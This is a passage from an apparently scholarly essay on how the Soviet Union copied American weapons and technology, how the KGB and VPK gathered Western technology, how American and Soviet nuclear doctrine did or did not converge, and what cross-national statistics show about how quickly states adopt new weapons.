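The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, less than two years after Stalin's order, and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories had built 847 by 1952, but by then the aircraft was out of date. The United States had been flying the B-47 jet bomber since the end of 1947, and over Korea the Soviet MiG-15 fighter had forced B-29s to stop flying daylight raids. The Tu-4 would have been about as vulnerable as the B-29, and it could not reach most of the United States and return. Its more lasting value was probably what Soviet industry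 learned by building it.

### The bomb, the missile, the computers and the shuttle

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The design closely followed the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had described that bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later acknowledged that the Soviet bomb was a copy. His colleagues had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but in 1949 they preferred the American one because it was known to work and failure under Stalin could be dangerous.

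The Soviet Union could not get plutonium through espionage, so it had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. This took most of the four years before its first test in 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one.

The Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile for air combat, reached the Soviet Union through China. Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese aircraft in September 1958, and in the usual account one lodged unexploded in a Chinese MiG. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service around 1961. The Sidewinder's simple design made it a good missile to copy, and Soviet engineers learned a great deal from it. By the 1980s they had designed their own missile, the R-73, which a pilot could aim by turning his head. It outclassed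 the Sidewinders of its day in close combat, and the United States later developed a missile of the same kind.

Soviet engineers also copied the architecture of IBM's System/360 computers, meaning the set of instructions that programs use. IBM began delivering the System/360 family in 1965. All the models could run the same programs, so a large library of software grew up around them. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build machines with the same architecture to run this software. The first of these ES computers, also called Ryad, appeared in the early 1970s. Their circuits came from factories in the Soviet bloc and were generally slower and less reliable than IBM's.

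Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, flew only once, without a crew, on 15 November 1988. It closely resembled the American Space Shuttle in size and shape, with a similar wing, cargo bay and heat-resistant tiles. The American orbiter carried its own main engines and took off with two solid-fuel boosters, but Buran had no main engines and rode on a separate rocket, Energia, which had four liquid-fuel boosters and could also launch other cargo. Buran landed automatically, while astronauts always landed the American Shuttle.

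In the 1970s, Soviet analysts concluded that the American Shuttle made no economic sense and suspected it had a military purpose they couldn't identify. The Soviet government approved an equivalent programme in 1976, largely as a precaution. Waltz would expect a threatened state to do this. Resende-Santos would find it harder to explain, because the Shuttle had not yet flown, let alone proved itself.

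| American original | Soviet counterpart | Lag | Main likeness | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29, in service 1944 | Tu-4, 1949 | 5 years | Airframe and most systems | Engines, cannon, radios, thickness of the skin |
| Plutonium bomb, tested 1945 | First Soviet bomb, 1949 | 4 years | Overall design | Few of importance |
| Sidewinder, in service 1956 | K-13, about 1961 | 5 years | Nearly the whole missile | Few of importance |
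| System/360, delivered from 1965 | ES computers, about 1972 | 7 years | Architecture and software | Circuits and manufacturing |
| Space Shuttle, first flight 1981 | Buran, 1988 | 7 years | Shape, size and heat protection | Engines, boosters, automatic landing |

### How the Soviet Union collected technology

Western governments learned how the Soviet Union organised this work largely from one KGB officer, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated stolen technology. He volunteered his services to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. Weiss's *Duping the Soviets* reports that he supplied 4,000 documents, and that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents described Directorate T, which the KGB had set up in 1970 to collect Western science and technology, and named more than 200 officers of its operating arm, Line X.

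The fullest public account is the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). In its account, weapons designers in twelve defence industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) turned their requests into lists with priorities and spending limits. It then divided the lists among the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), East European intelligence services, the foreign trade ministry and several scientific bodies. The VPK requested technical documents on three models of IBM's System/370, the successor to the 360, and offered more than 50,000 rubles, then worth about $140,000, for documents on the Space Shuttle's control system. Each year the industries reported what they had received and how much money it had saved them.

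About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified and came from technical databases, conferences and NASA publications. But the intelligence services and their East European partners obtained about 90 percent of the items that the Soviets judged most significant for military research.

A separate programme bought factory equipment in bulk, often through private dealers who used false papers and dummy firms. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, at one time had more than 75 firms in several countries. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. This equipment let Soviet factories use Western production methods without first learning to build it themselves.

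Between 1976 and 1980, the VPK programme brought in more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. The Soviets used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve their weapons and military equipment. They estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years in developing a radar that could pick out aircraft flying below. American officials had cited Soviet progress with this kind of radar when they cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977. Weisskopf (1985) reports in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.* that Soviet technicians were already adapting American fighter radar technology at the time.

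### The interests behind the figures

The 1985 report names no authors. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates told the recipient that he might find the report's "graphics and style familiar", which suggests that it came from the CIA, where Gates was in charge of analysis. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, used the report to argue that Western technology was subsidising the Soviet military build-up, and it ends by calling for stricter export controls. Its compilers therefore had a reason to make the losses look large. The Soviet officials whose figures they used also had a reason to exaggerate, since a manager who reported big savings looked more important. The report concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but still calls the estimates conservative.

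The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases, or 2.5 billion over the five-year plan, and recorded savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs. The comparison is rough, because the VPK may not have spent the whole fund and it counted savings on only some of what it acquired. But the programme may have cost about as much as it saved, in which case its main benefit was the time it saved.

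The report's best-known claim is that more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year benefited from Western technology. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Weinberger said that this technology raised the technical level of 66 percent of them and shortened or eliminated research stages in 27 percent. Only 5 percent were new projects, and 2 percent changed direction. An annex lists systems that had benefited or would benefit, including the T-64 tank and the BESM-6 computer. Both were Soviet designs, so "benefited" covered limited improvements, such as a better gun barrel, as well as full copies.

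Weiss also had a stake in his story, because he had proposed that the CIA feed the KGB faulty products based on the shopping lists in Vetrov's documents. He calls the resulting operation a great success that the Soviets never detected. He writes that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline and that the Soviet shuttle was a rejected NASA design. He offers no evidence for the shuttle claim, which Buran's propulsion and launcher make doubtful. He also writes that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, but according to the 1985 report, collectors met about a third of the VPK's requirements each year. The two figures may cover different lists and periods.

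### Whether copying closed the gap

The Soviet Union obtained a modern bomber, an atomic bomb and a guided missile within about five years of the United States, and copying made each of them quicker or safer to develop. But Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying microchips condemned the Soviet electronics industry to backwardness. He describes how Alexander Shokin, who ran the industry, ordered engineers to copy an American chip exactly. American firms were improving their chips so quickly that a perfect copy was out of date by the time production began. Soviet engineers also could not learn from a stolen chip how to make millions of them reliably.

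The 1985 report supports Miller's account of how far the copying went. It traces most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals, and notes that the Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor had an equivalent part number, KR580IK80A. But it differs from Miller on the result, estimating that the Western lead in microelectronics fell from ten or twelve years in the mid-1970s to between four and six in 1985. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics.

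Sagdeev's estimate seems more believable because he had seen the industry from inside, while the American analysts had reason to stress what stolen machines could do. The two estimates may also have measured different things, since a country can make a few good chips long before it can mass-produce them cheaply. The report warned that copying would soon get harder because Soviet engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in each new circuit and then master the steps for making it.

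A lag of four years mattered little once the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, because a bomb built to a four-year-old design still destroys a city. The same lag in chips puts everything built around them at a disadvantage. This suggests that copying works well where a design stays useful for a long time and badly where rivals replace it every few years.

Miller's argument also depends on what would have happened without copying. Soviet designers had built good computers, including the BESM-6 of the 1960s, and some of them thought the decision to follow IBM ruined a promising industry. But Weiss says Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products, and the 1985 report likewise points to weaknesses in engineering and integration rather than in basic science. If so, original Soviet chips would have run into the same production problems, and copying was more a symptom of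 the lag than its cause. Copying may still have prolonged the lag by teaching a generation of engineers to wait for the next American model.

### Why weapons may have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a rising state can no longer copy the leader's weapons cheaply, contrary to what scholars often assume. They accept that it could before the First World War. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, yet by 1912–13 Japan was commissioning battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. Germany caught up with the *Dreadnought* almost as easily. China, however, was still struggling to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005, despite a huge economy and extensive computer espionage.

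Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Each added component can interfere with others, and tolerances have become much finer. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch spoiled its protection against radar.

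Modern weapons are harder to copy for two reasons. First, the copier needs laboratories, test equipment and skilled workers that are now too specialised for civilian industry to supply. In the First World War a car maker could switch to aircraft engines, but no commercial firm needs the machine tools used to make modern military engines. Second, the copier needs knowledge that nobody has written down, so a spy cannot steal it from a computer. For example, an engineer with thirty years' experience may know that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why.

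Gilli and Gilli give the example of a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer. It gave Moscow information on the propellers that made American submarines quiet, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Later events support their argument less well, because the Soviet Union was able to buy the capability it lacked. In the early 1980s it bought suitable machines from Toshiba in Japan, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules. Analysts still dispute how much these machines contributed to quieter Soviet submarines.

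Robert Farley similarly argues in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and intellectual property law hold back countries such as China, and that legal arms sales with shared production may spread technology better than espionage does. If he is right, some of the difficulty that seems to come from complexity comes from policy, and could change if policy does. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China's problems extend to jet engines and aerospace software. They note that a failure rate of one in a thousand is unacceptable in the engine of a single-engined fighter.

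Other evidence is less favourable to Gilli and Gilli. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) finds that China's armed forces spend most of their technical effort on absorbing foreign inventions, which they would be unlikely to do if it seldom worked. By most outside estimates, China has also built more J-20 stealth fighters than the United States built F-22s, though nobody outside the two governments can say how well the aircraft compare. Gilli and Gilli's figures are also less certain than they look. They put combat aircraft of the 1950s at tens of thousands of components, while MiGFlug gives the B-29 of 1944 about 105,000 parts. The sources may be counting different things, but if the larger number is roughly right, the Soviet Union copied a very complex machine in two years.

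The Soviet Union made its copy with three complete examples to study and an industry only a few years behind America's. Both conditions are rarer today, and neither would have helped much with copying software. The argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy is therefore probably right about stealth aircraft and submarines, but simpler weapons remain easy to copy.

### Soviet originals and American borrowing

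The Soviet Union also produced original designs. It launched the first satellite in 1957 on the R-7, a rocket of its own design, although its missile engineers had begun by copying the German V-2. The T-64 tank of the 1960s had a mechanical loader, which cut the crew from four to three, and layered armour that most Western tanks lacked for another decade or more. Soviet engineers also developed very efficient rocket engines of a kind that the United States did not match for decades, and from 2000 an American firm powered its Atlas rockets with engines bought from Russia.

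Although the 1985 report emphasizes theft, it rates the Soviets as equal to the West or slightly better in tank, artillery and anti-aircraft missile technology. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* describes aircraft from some Soviet design bureaus as, to a significant degree, copies of Western subsystems. It also states that the Soviet technology base could have supported much of the country's tactical weaponry without foreign help.

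Even when their weapons were alike, the two countries made them differently. According to a US government study held by the Reagan Library (1986), Soviet arms makers relied on semi-skilled labour, general-purpose machine tools and long production runs, and preferred small upgrades to new systems. Soviet designers who received American plans had to adapt them to those factories, as Tupolev's engineers had done with sheet metal.

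Democracies copied as well. American engineers received parts of Germany's V-1 flying bomb in July 1944 and were testing their own version by October, faster than the Soviet Union copied any American weapon. The V-1 was a crude machine, so this speed is little evidence about political systems, but the United States was plainly willing to copy an enemy's design when it was useful. In the 1970s, Lockheed's engineers worked out the shape of the first stealth aircraft with the help of a radar theory that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962. The Soviet Union had allowed the publication because it saw no military value in it.

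The Soviet Union still copied far more than the United States did during the Cold War, because it was behind in more fields and export controls kept it from buying technology that Japan and West Germany could license openly. The 1985 report adds poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy, which are closer to being effects of the regime. Those weaknesses do not seem to have affected whether the Soviet Union wanted American technology, or how fast it could copy one important weapon when Stalin put all of industry behind it. They did more harm in electronics, where thousands of managers had to improve products every year without orders from the top.

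## Doctrinal texts and interviews: American and Soviet nuclear strategy

The Soviet Union started by copying the American bomb and German missiles, and by the 1970s its nuclear forces were roughly equal to those of the United States. Waltz expects rivals to grow alike in their strategies as well as their weapons, so the two governments should also have come to think alike about nuclear war. The debate over whether they did is largely about three ideas. Mutual deterrence means neither side attacks because the other could retaliate with devastating force. Damage limitation means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch or in flight. Launch on warning means firing one's missiles once sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land.

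The strongest version of mutual deterrence is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green summarises it as the theory that once arsenals are large enough and safe from surprise attack, no state can start a nuclear war without bringing ruin on itself. On this theory, extra weapons gain a state nothing, and defences are dangerous because they may make the other side doubt that it could retaliate.

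### The case for a separate Soviet way of thinking

In the mid-1970s, many American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders understood deterrence much as they did. Snyder challenged this assumption in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a report for RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. The United States had recently adopted plans for limited nuclear strikes, hoping that both sides would show restraint even after the first explosions. Snyder argued that such restraint conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Strategic culture*, he traced these beliefs to Russian history and the interests of the Soviet armed forces. If he was right, Moscow might answer a small American strike with a very large one.

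Snyder called these beliefs strategic culture. His definition, which E-International Relations quotes, covers the ideas, emotional responses and "patterns of habitual behaviour" that a country's strategists share. He cautioned that the evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that beliefs could slowly change with technology, and that leaders in a crisis might ignore doctrine.

The strategist Colin Gray put more weight on history and geography. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) presents his view that Americans could not reliably predict Soviet conduct using their own logic. The German invasion of June 1941 had left Soviet leaders preoccupied with attack from Central Europe. They worried about a rearmed Germany with nuclear artillery, while American planners worried about long-range bombers and missiles. The idea of national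 styles soon reached the Pentagon, whose nuclear agency paid the Hudson Institute (1981) for a long report on American and Soviet strategic culture.

Ermarth (1978), who had directed strategic studies at RAND, wrote in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* that American doctrine aimed to prevent nuclear war by threatening catastrophic damage, and offered little beyond punishing the enemy if deterrence failed. Soviet doctrine also aimed to prevent war, but if war came, Soviet forces were to help the country survive and defeat the main enemy in some meaningful sense. The concept of stability, central to American writing, was hard to find in Soviet writing.

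Ermarth attributes the Soviet position partly to ideology. In Marxist theory, history ends in the victory of socialism, and a party that admitted missiles could prevent this would weaken its own claim to rule. Soviet writers also feared that officers who thought nuclear war hopeless would stop preparing for it. Yet he grants that any state facing a powerful and hostile America, Marxist or not, might reasonably refuse to give up on survival.

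Ermarth blamed the American failure to see these differences on the assumption that the two sides were converging. He thought strategy was more like politics than natural science. But American strategic thought had grown out of the natural sciences, where a correct answer is correct in every country, so Americans expected Soviet planners to reach it eventually.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, argued in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War* (Commentary, July 1977) that Soviet strategists did not regard nuclear war as mutual suicide and believed that the better-prepared country could win. That October, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported his prediction that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

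Pipes had also led Team B, a panel that the director of central intelligence formed in 1976 to check whether official estimates were too lenient. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, notes that its members were already known for taking a darker view of Soviet intentions. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted as much superiority as it could get. Its members could point to a large missile programme and a military literature full of plans for winning. But officers everywhere have to write about how to fight, and a Soviet reader could have found American field manuals just as warlike.

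### The ABM Treaty and the case for convergence

Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected the American case against missile defences when he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. Within five years Soviet policy had moved to the American position. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each of them to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A government that expected to fight and survive a nuclear war would presumably want to shoot down as many missiles as it could, rather than accept these limits.

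Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the negotiations, concluded that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual deterrence. He thought they considered this balance basically stable and had stopped seeking military superiority. He knew the Soviet sources unusually well and later obtained a nearly complete run of *Military Thought*, a restricted journal for senior officers. But Hines points out that on the crucial question of whether the Soviets accepted their own vulnerability, Garthoff relied mainly on published material and conversations with Soviet diplomats.

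Soviet diplomats had an interest in reassuring him. A Hoover Institution commentary claims that after Glassboro the Soviet Union worked hard to persuade Americans that it shared their terms, while most Soviet military writing stayed secret. If so, Soviet negotiators borrowed American vocabulary much as Lenin's delegation borrowed pacifism in 1922.

The treaty can also be explained without any shared belief about vulnerability. American defensive technology was ahead, and a Soviet government that expected to lose a race in interceptors had good reason to prevent one. Brezhnev relied on advice from Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Keldysh opposed large investments in missile defence. Scientists in both countries could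 see that a large attack would overwhelm any defence they knew how to build. If this explanation is right, the treaty is closer to parallel invention than to emulation.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States put its one missile defense site beside missile silos in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, while the Soviet Union went on defending Moscow. An American strategist would say that the North Dakota site protected the ability to retaliate and the Moscow system protected the leadership. However, the Soviets had begun the Moscow system in the 1960s, before the treaty, and may simply have kept what they had.

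Their offensive forces were also less alike than they looked. Both countries had a triad of land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers, but around 1980 the Soviet Union had roughly three-quarters of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, compared with about a quarter for the United States. Soviet officials knew that Americans thought heavy land-based missiles destabilising, because they threaten the other side's silos and are themselves tempting targets. The Soviet Union built them anyway, and the reasons Burr and Savranskaya report have little to do with culture or communism: such missiles were cheaper, and Soviet geography made submarines harder to deploy.

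Later arms control did not settle the difference over stability either. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that both sides used the phrase "strategic stability" in the 1980s talks on reducing strategic arms but meant different things by it, and that the START I treaty of 1991 reflected the American meaning because Washington had prevailed.

### American war plans and the changes of 1974 and 1980

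Secret American war plans resembled Soviet ones more closely than American public statements did. The first unified American plan, for fiscal year 1962, targeted 1,043 points in communist countries, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Documents described by Burr and Savranskaya show that the United States kept a preemptive option. The next plan, which shaped American planning until the mid-1970s, defined this as launching after "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. Soviet generals wanted the same option for the same reason, apparently without knowing the American plans.

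Ermarth partly recognized this problem. He distinguished war planning from weapons procurement and public debate, and observed that American officers might target missile silos even though official policy was against having the ability to destroy them. An analyst who compares American speeches with Soviet military manuals will therefore exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

In January 1974 President Nixon ordered plans for smaller, more selective strikes. James Schlesinger, his defence secretary, told Hines he had worried that the Soviets increasingly believed Washington would use short-range nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe but never its intercontinental ones. An American threat to start an intercontinental exchange for Germany's sake was hard to believe if both homelands were certain to be destroyed. Limited options were meant to make the threat credible again by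 giving a president something to order short of general destruction.

This took the United States further from Soviet practice, because Soviet doctrine had no place for a limited exchange between the two homelands. Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which President Carter signed in July 1980, is a more plausible case of emulation. It put more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders, command posts and military forces. A member of Team B told the broadcaster WGBH that the directive followed from a second panel, which had also found that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. He said the United States accepted this as fact and adjusted its own strategy.

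Carter administration officials gave a different reason. According to Hines, they wanted to threaten what they thought Soviet leaders valued most: their personal power, the Soviet state and control of Eastern Europe. They leaked the substance of the directive so that Moscow would know. They designed this threat for a particular opponent, and it would have made little sense as a copy of Soviet targeting.

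The two motives can coexist, and both led to plans for fighting a longer and more selective war. Green attributes Carter's change of policy more to new American interpretations of Soviet doctrine and civil defence than to any new Soviet weapon. If those interpretations were wrong, the United States moved towards a Soviet strategy that American analysts had partly imagined. The former Soviet officials whom Hines interviewed had read PD-59 as a plan to kill the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack.

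### Interviews with former Soviet officials

Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst of Soviet strategy, began interviewing Soviet officials in Moscow in 1990. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored the resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), and the contractor BDM produced it. Its second volume records interviews with 21 Soviet officials and analysts and seven Americans. The Soviet group included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, officers of the missile forces, managers from the defence industry, and Communist Party staff who oversaw it.

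Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could, and tried to keep one interviewee's answers from influencing another's. At first many would meet him only in groups, and a few took three or four years to trust him. Akhromeev gave two interviews before killing himself in 1991. Soviet archives for the years after 1963 were almost entirely closed, so Hines checked the answers against *Military Thought* and lectures that an Afghan colonel had copied at the Soviet General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975.

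The interviews contradict Pipes on the main point. Soviet commanders understood by the late 1960s that they could not win a nuclear war in any useful sense, and a 1968 defence ministry study concluded that this held even if the Soviet Union struck first. During a 1972 exercise, officers briefed the leadership on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

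Garthoff was right that Soviet leaders believed in deterrence, but the interviews undermine his claim that they were content with parity. The officials interviewed admitted that the Soviet Union had sought superiority. They thought the balance inherently unstable, because better accuracy could quickly multiply an arsenal's power. By Soviet estimates, accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of American nuclear forces by the early 1980s. Soviet planners therefore felt safe only if they were ahead, and even a lead in the number of missiles did not reassure them.

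The Soviets preferred to preempt if they saw the United States preparing to launch, though they doubted that preemption would succeed. It remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union hardened its silos and built better warning systems, which made launch on warning feasible by about the end of the 1970s. RAND's *Soviet concepts and capabilities for limited nuclear war* found that Soviet plans for Europe still leaned strongly towards preemption, so the renunciation may have applied more clearly to a war between the two homelands.

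Snyder's prediction about limited war was largely accurate. Under Soviet doctrine, any nuclear use would bring a massive response, and the officers doubted that anyone could control escalation. But several admitted that leaders would have decided at the time how to answer a small strike on a remote target. By the late 1970s the General Staff was also considering limited nuclear war in Europe, which fits Snyder's caveat that beliefs can change slowly.

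Hines and colleagues attribute much of the size of the Soviet arsenal to defence manufacturers, which they conclude decided much of what the armed forces received. At one point the country was developing 12 types of intercontinental missile at once. The officials they interviewed described improvements in quality as mostly imitative, including missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. The number of weapons depended more on factories' need for orders. If this is right, American analysts often mistook the results of industrial policy for signs of military intentions. Andrew Marshall, whose office had sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded.

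The interviews warrant some skepticism. Officials interviewed after the Cold War had reason to present themselves as prudent, and former officers had reason to blame industry for waste. Interviews with one retired general, Andrian Danilevich, make up about a third of the interview volume. But the officials also admitted to seeking superiority and favouring preemption, which they would have left out if they cared only about their reputations.

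Other research supports the view that Soviet leaders were frightened. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examined the missile programme that had alarmed Pipes and helped provoke the American build-up. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes his conclusion that Moscow very probably had no plan for winning a nuclear war and lacked the forces to do so. Brendan Green and Austin Long's *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017) argues that Soviet leaders were unsure they could keep a force able to survive an American first strike, despite great efforts to build one.

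Green and Long's argument changes what convergence would look like. If retaliation was never quite secure, a sensible government would keep competing. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green's later book extends this reasoning to the United States, arguing that it too had rational grounds for seeking nuclear advantages. The two sides may therefore have thought alike, since neither trusted the stalemate that MAD describes. A defender of the theory can answer that both were mistaken, because neither came close to being able to launch a first strike that would have spared its own cities.

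### Doctrine, plans and circular explanations

Soviet texts could be used to support almost any conclusion. Garthoff wrote that the Soviet state accepted deterrence from 1963 until 1987, while another American specialist, John Dziak, thought Soviet strategists had always been passionately concerned with fighting wars. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* observed in 1980 that hawks and doves could both produce many quotations. Brezhnev publicly called nuclear war "madness" and in 1982 pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, as Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reported. These statements were closer than the military manuals to what Brezhnev's own officials later told Hines, although Pipes's supporters could dismiss them as propaganda.

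Even sincere doctrine may be a poor guide to what leaders will do. Lambeth (1978), in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, warned that Soviet doctrine did not bind political leaders, who would probably be cautious in a confrontation with the United States. American doctrine was not binding either, since no plan could oblige a president to fire.

Another problem with strategic culture, raised by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston in 1995, is that early writers such as Gray defined culture so broadly that it included behaviour. An analyst who infers a Soviet preference for preemption from Soviet missiles cannot then use that preference to explain the missiles. Johnston wanted to identify beliefs from separate evidence, then check whether behaviour followed them. Gray replied in *Strategic culture as context* that culture surrounds everything strategists do, so nobody can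 cleanly separate it from their behaviour.

The dispute over whether strategic culture includes behaviour continues. NSI's *Strategic Culture* (2023) still includes patterned behaviour in its definition, while a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) says the question is urgent only for theorists. Gray may well be right about how people live, but Johnston's objection is decisive for anyone trying to test convergence. The interviews show why. Soviet beliefs and behaviour did not match, because officers who thought nuclear war unwinnable received far more missiles than that belief required.

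### Which ideas converged, and the effect of regime

| Idea | United States | Soviet Union | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by retaliation | Official policy from the 1950s | Accepted by the late 1960s | Yes |
| Preemptive option | In war plans from the early 1960s | Preferred until 1980 | Already alike, probably without copying |
| Launch on warning | Kept as an option | Feasible by about the end of the 1970s | Yes |
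| Missile defence | One site, closed in 1976 | One site around Moscow | Yes, by treaty |
| Limited nuclear strikes | Expanded from 1974 | Rejected between the homelands, considered for Europe | Partly |
| Parity as a source of stability | Accepted in official policy | Not trusted | No |

American and Soviet ideas converged most clearly where they followed from the weapons themselves. A missile that arrives in thirty minutes gives any government reason to consider firing first or firing on warning. The two sides differed most about limits and stability, which depended less on the technology.

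Regime type explains some of this difference. The Communist Party's ideology made it awkward to admit that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Soviet commanders suppressed several studies that reached this conclusion. Soviet officers also held most of the expertise, whereas American civilians could challenge their generals in public. Soviet arms manufacturers grew more powerful in a system where no legislature or newspaper could attack their budgets. But an open political system did not make American analysis accurate. Hines, who had worked inside it, recalls that officials on both sides of the debate attacked anyone who pointed out that the evidence was ambiguous.

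Regime type might have mattered more once a war had begun. In *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*, Strauch (1976) expected collective decision-making to make Soviet conduct steadier and more conservative, while American conduct would depend heavily on the president's character. This prediction reverses the usual contrast between a cautious democracy and a reckless dictatorship, and nobody has been able to test it.

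The Soviet Union's geographic and military position explains its rejection of limited nuclear war at least as much as its regime does. A nuclear war confined to Europe would have been limited for Americans, but it would have taken place at the Soviet border, so any government in Moscow had reason to reject the idea. Russia's later conduct supports this explanation. In 1993, with its conventional forces in decline, Russia dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and by 2000 its doctrine allowed nuclear use against a large conventional attack. NATO had relied on a similar threat when it had the weaker conventional forces in Europe. Russia's regime had also changed, so the effect of position can't be fully separated from that of regime, but a belief rooted in centuries of Russian history should have taken longer to change.

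## Statistical studies across many countries

By comparing many countries, researchers can partly separate the effect of a state's regime from the effects of its wealth and its neighbours, since both democracies and dictatorships can be rich or poor and can have dangerous neighbours. Most of the statistical work examines when states acquire a weapon. Those results do not by themselves show whether two rivals' forces have become more alike than other states' forces, because states everywhere may be acquiring the same weapon.

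### How quickly states adopt new weapons

*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) has the widest coverage. It records when each independent state, apart from today's smallest, began using each of 29 weapons, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. It measures the speed of adoption by the adoption lag, the number of years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a particular state. For example, France adopted the first field gun with an effective recoil mechanism in 1898 and Germany adopted one in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years.

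The breech-loading rifle spread much as Resende-Santos would expect. Prussia pioneered it, and only a few Prussian allies adopted it before Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 all but a few states had it. The Prussian general staff, which is much harder to test than a rifle, became famous in the same wars but took decades to spread as far.

Hariri and Wingender then compared lags across 1,064 combinations of state and weapon, allowing for differences between weapons. They estimated how much sooner a state adopted a weapon if it was at war within ten years of the weapon's introduction, if a neighbour adopted the weapon in that time, if its material capabilities (an index of population, industry and military strength) or its income per head were above the world median, and if it was a democracy. The table gives the difference in years, with a minus sign for slower adoption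 and an asterisk for an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Condition | Considered alone | All five together | All five, comparing each state with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Neighbour adopts | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| High material capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| High income per head | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

Democracies seem to adopt weapons four and a half years sooner, but most of that advantage disappears once the other conditions are included. Hariri and Wingender think this is because democracies tend to be richer and closer to Western Europe, where many of the weapons originated. In the last column, which controls for everything permanent about a state, such as its location, only war and a neighbour's adoption still make a clear difference. Wealth and capabilities may matter just as much as before, but this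 method can hardly detect their effect because countries rarely change their rank in either.

The estimate for democracy gives no sign that regime type affects how fast states acquire weapons, but a moderate effect remains possible. The margin of error in the last column runs from about three years slower to almost three years faster, which is wide given that the leading states' average lag is only five to ten years. The estimate also depends on states that changed regime between one weapon and another, so a country that was never a democracy, such as China, cannot contribute to it directly.

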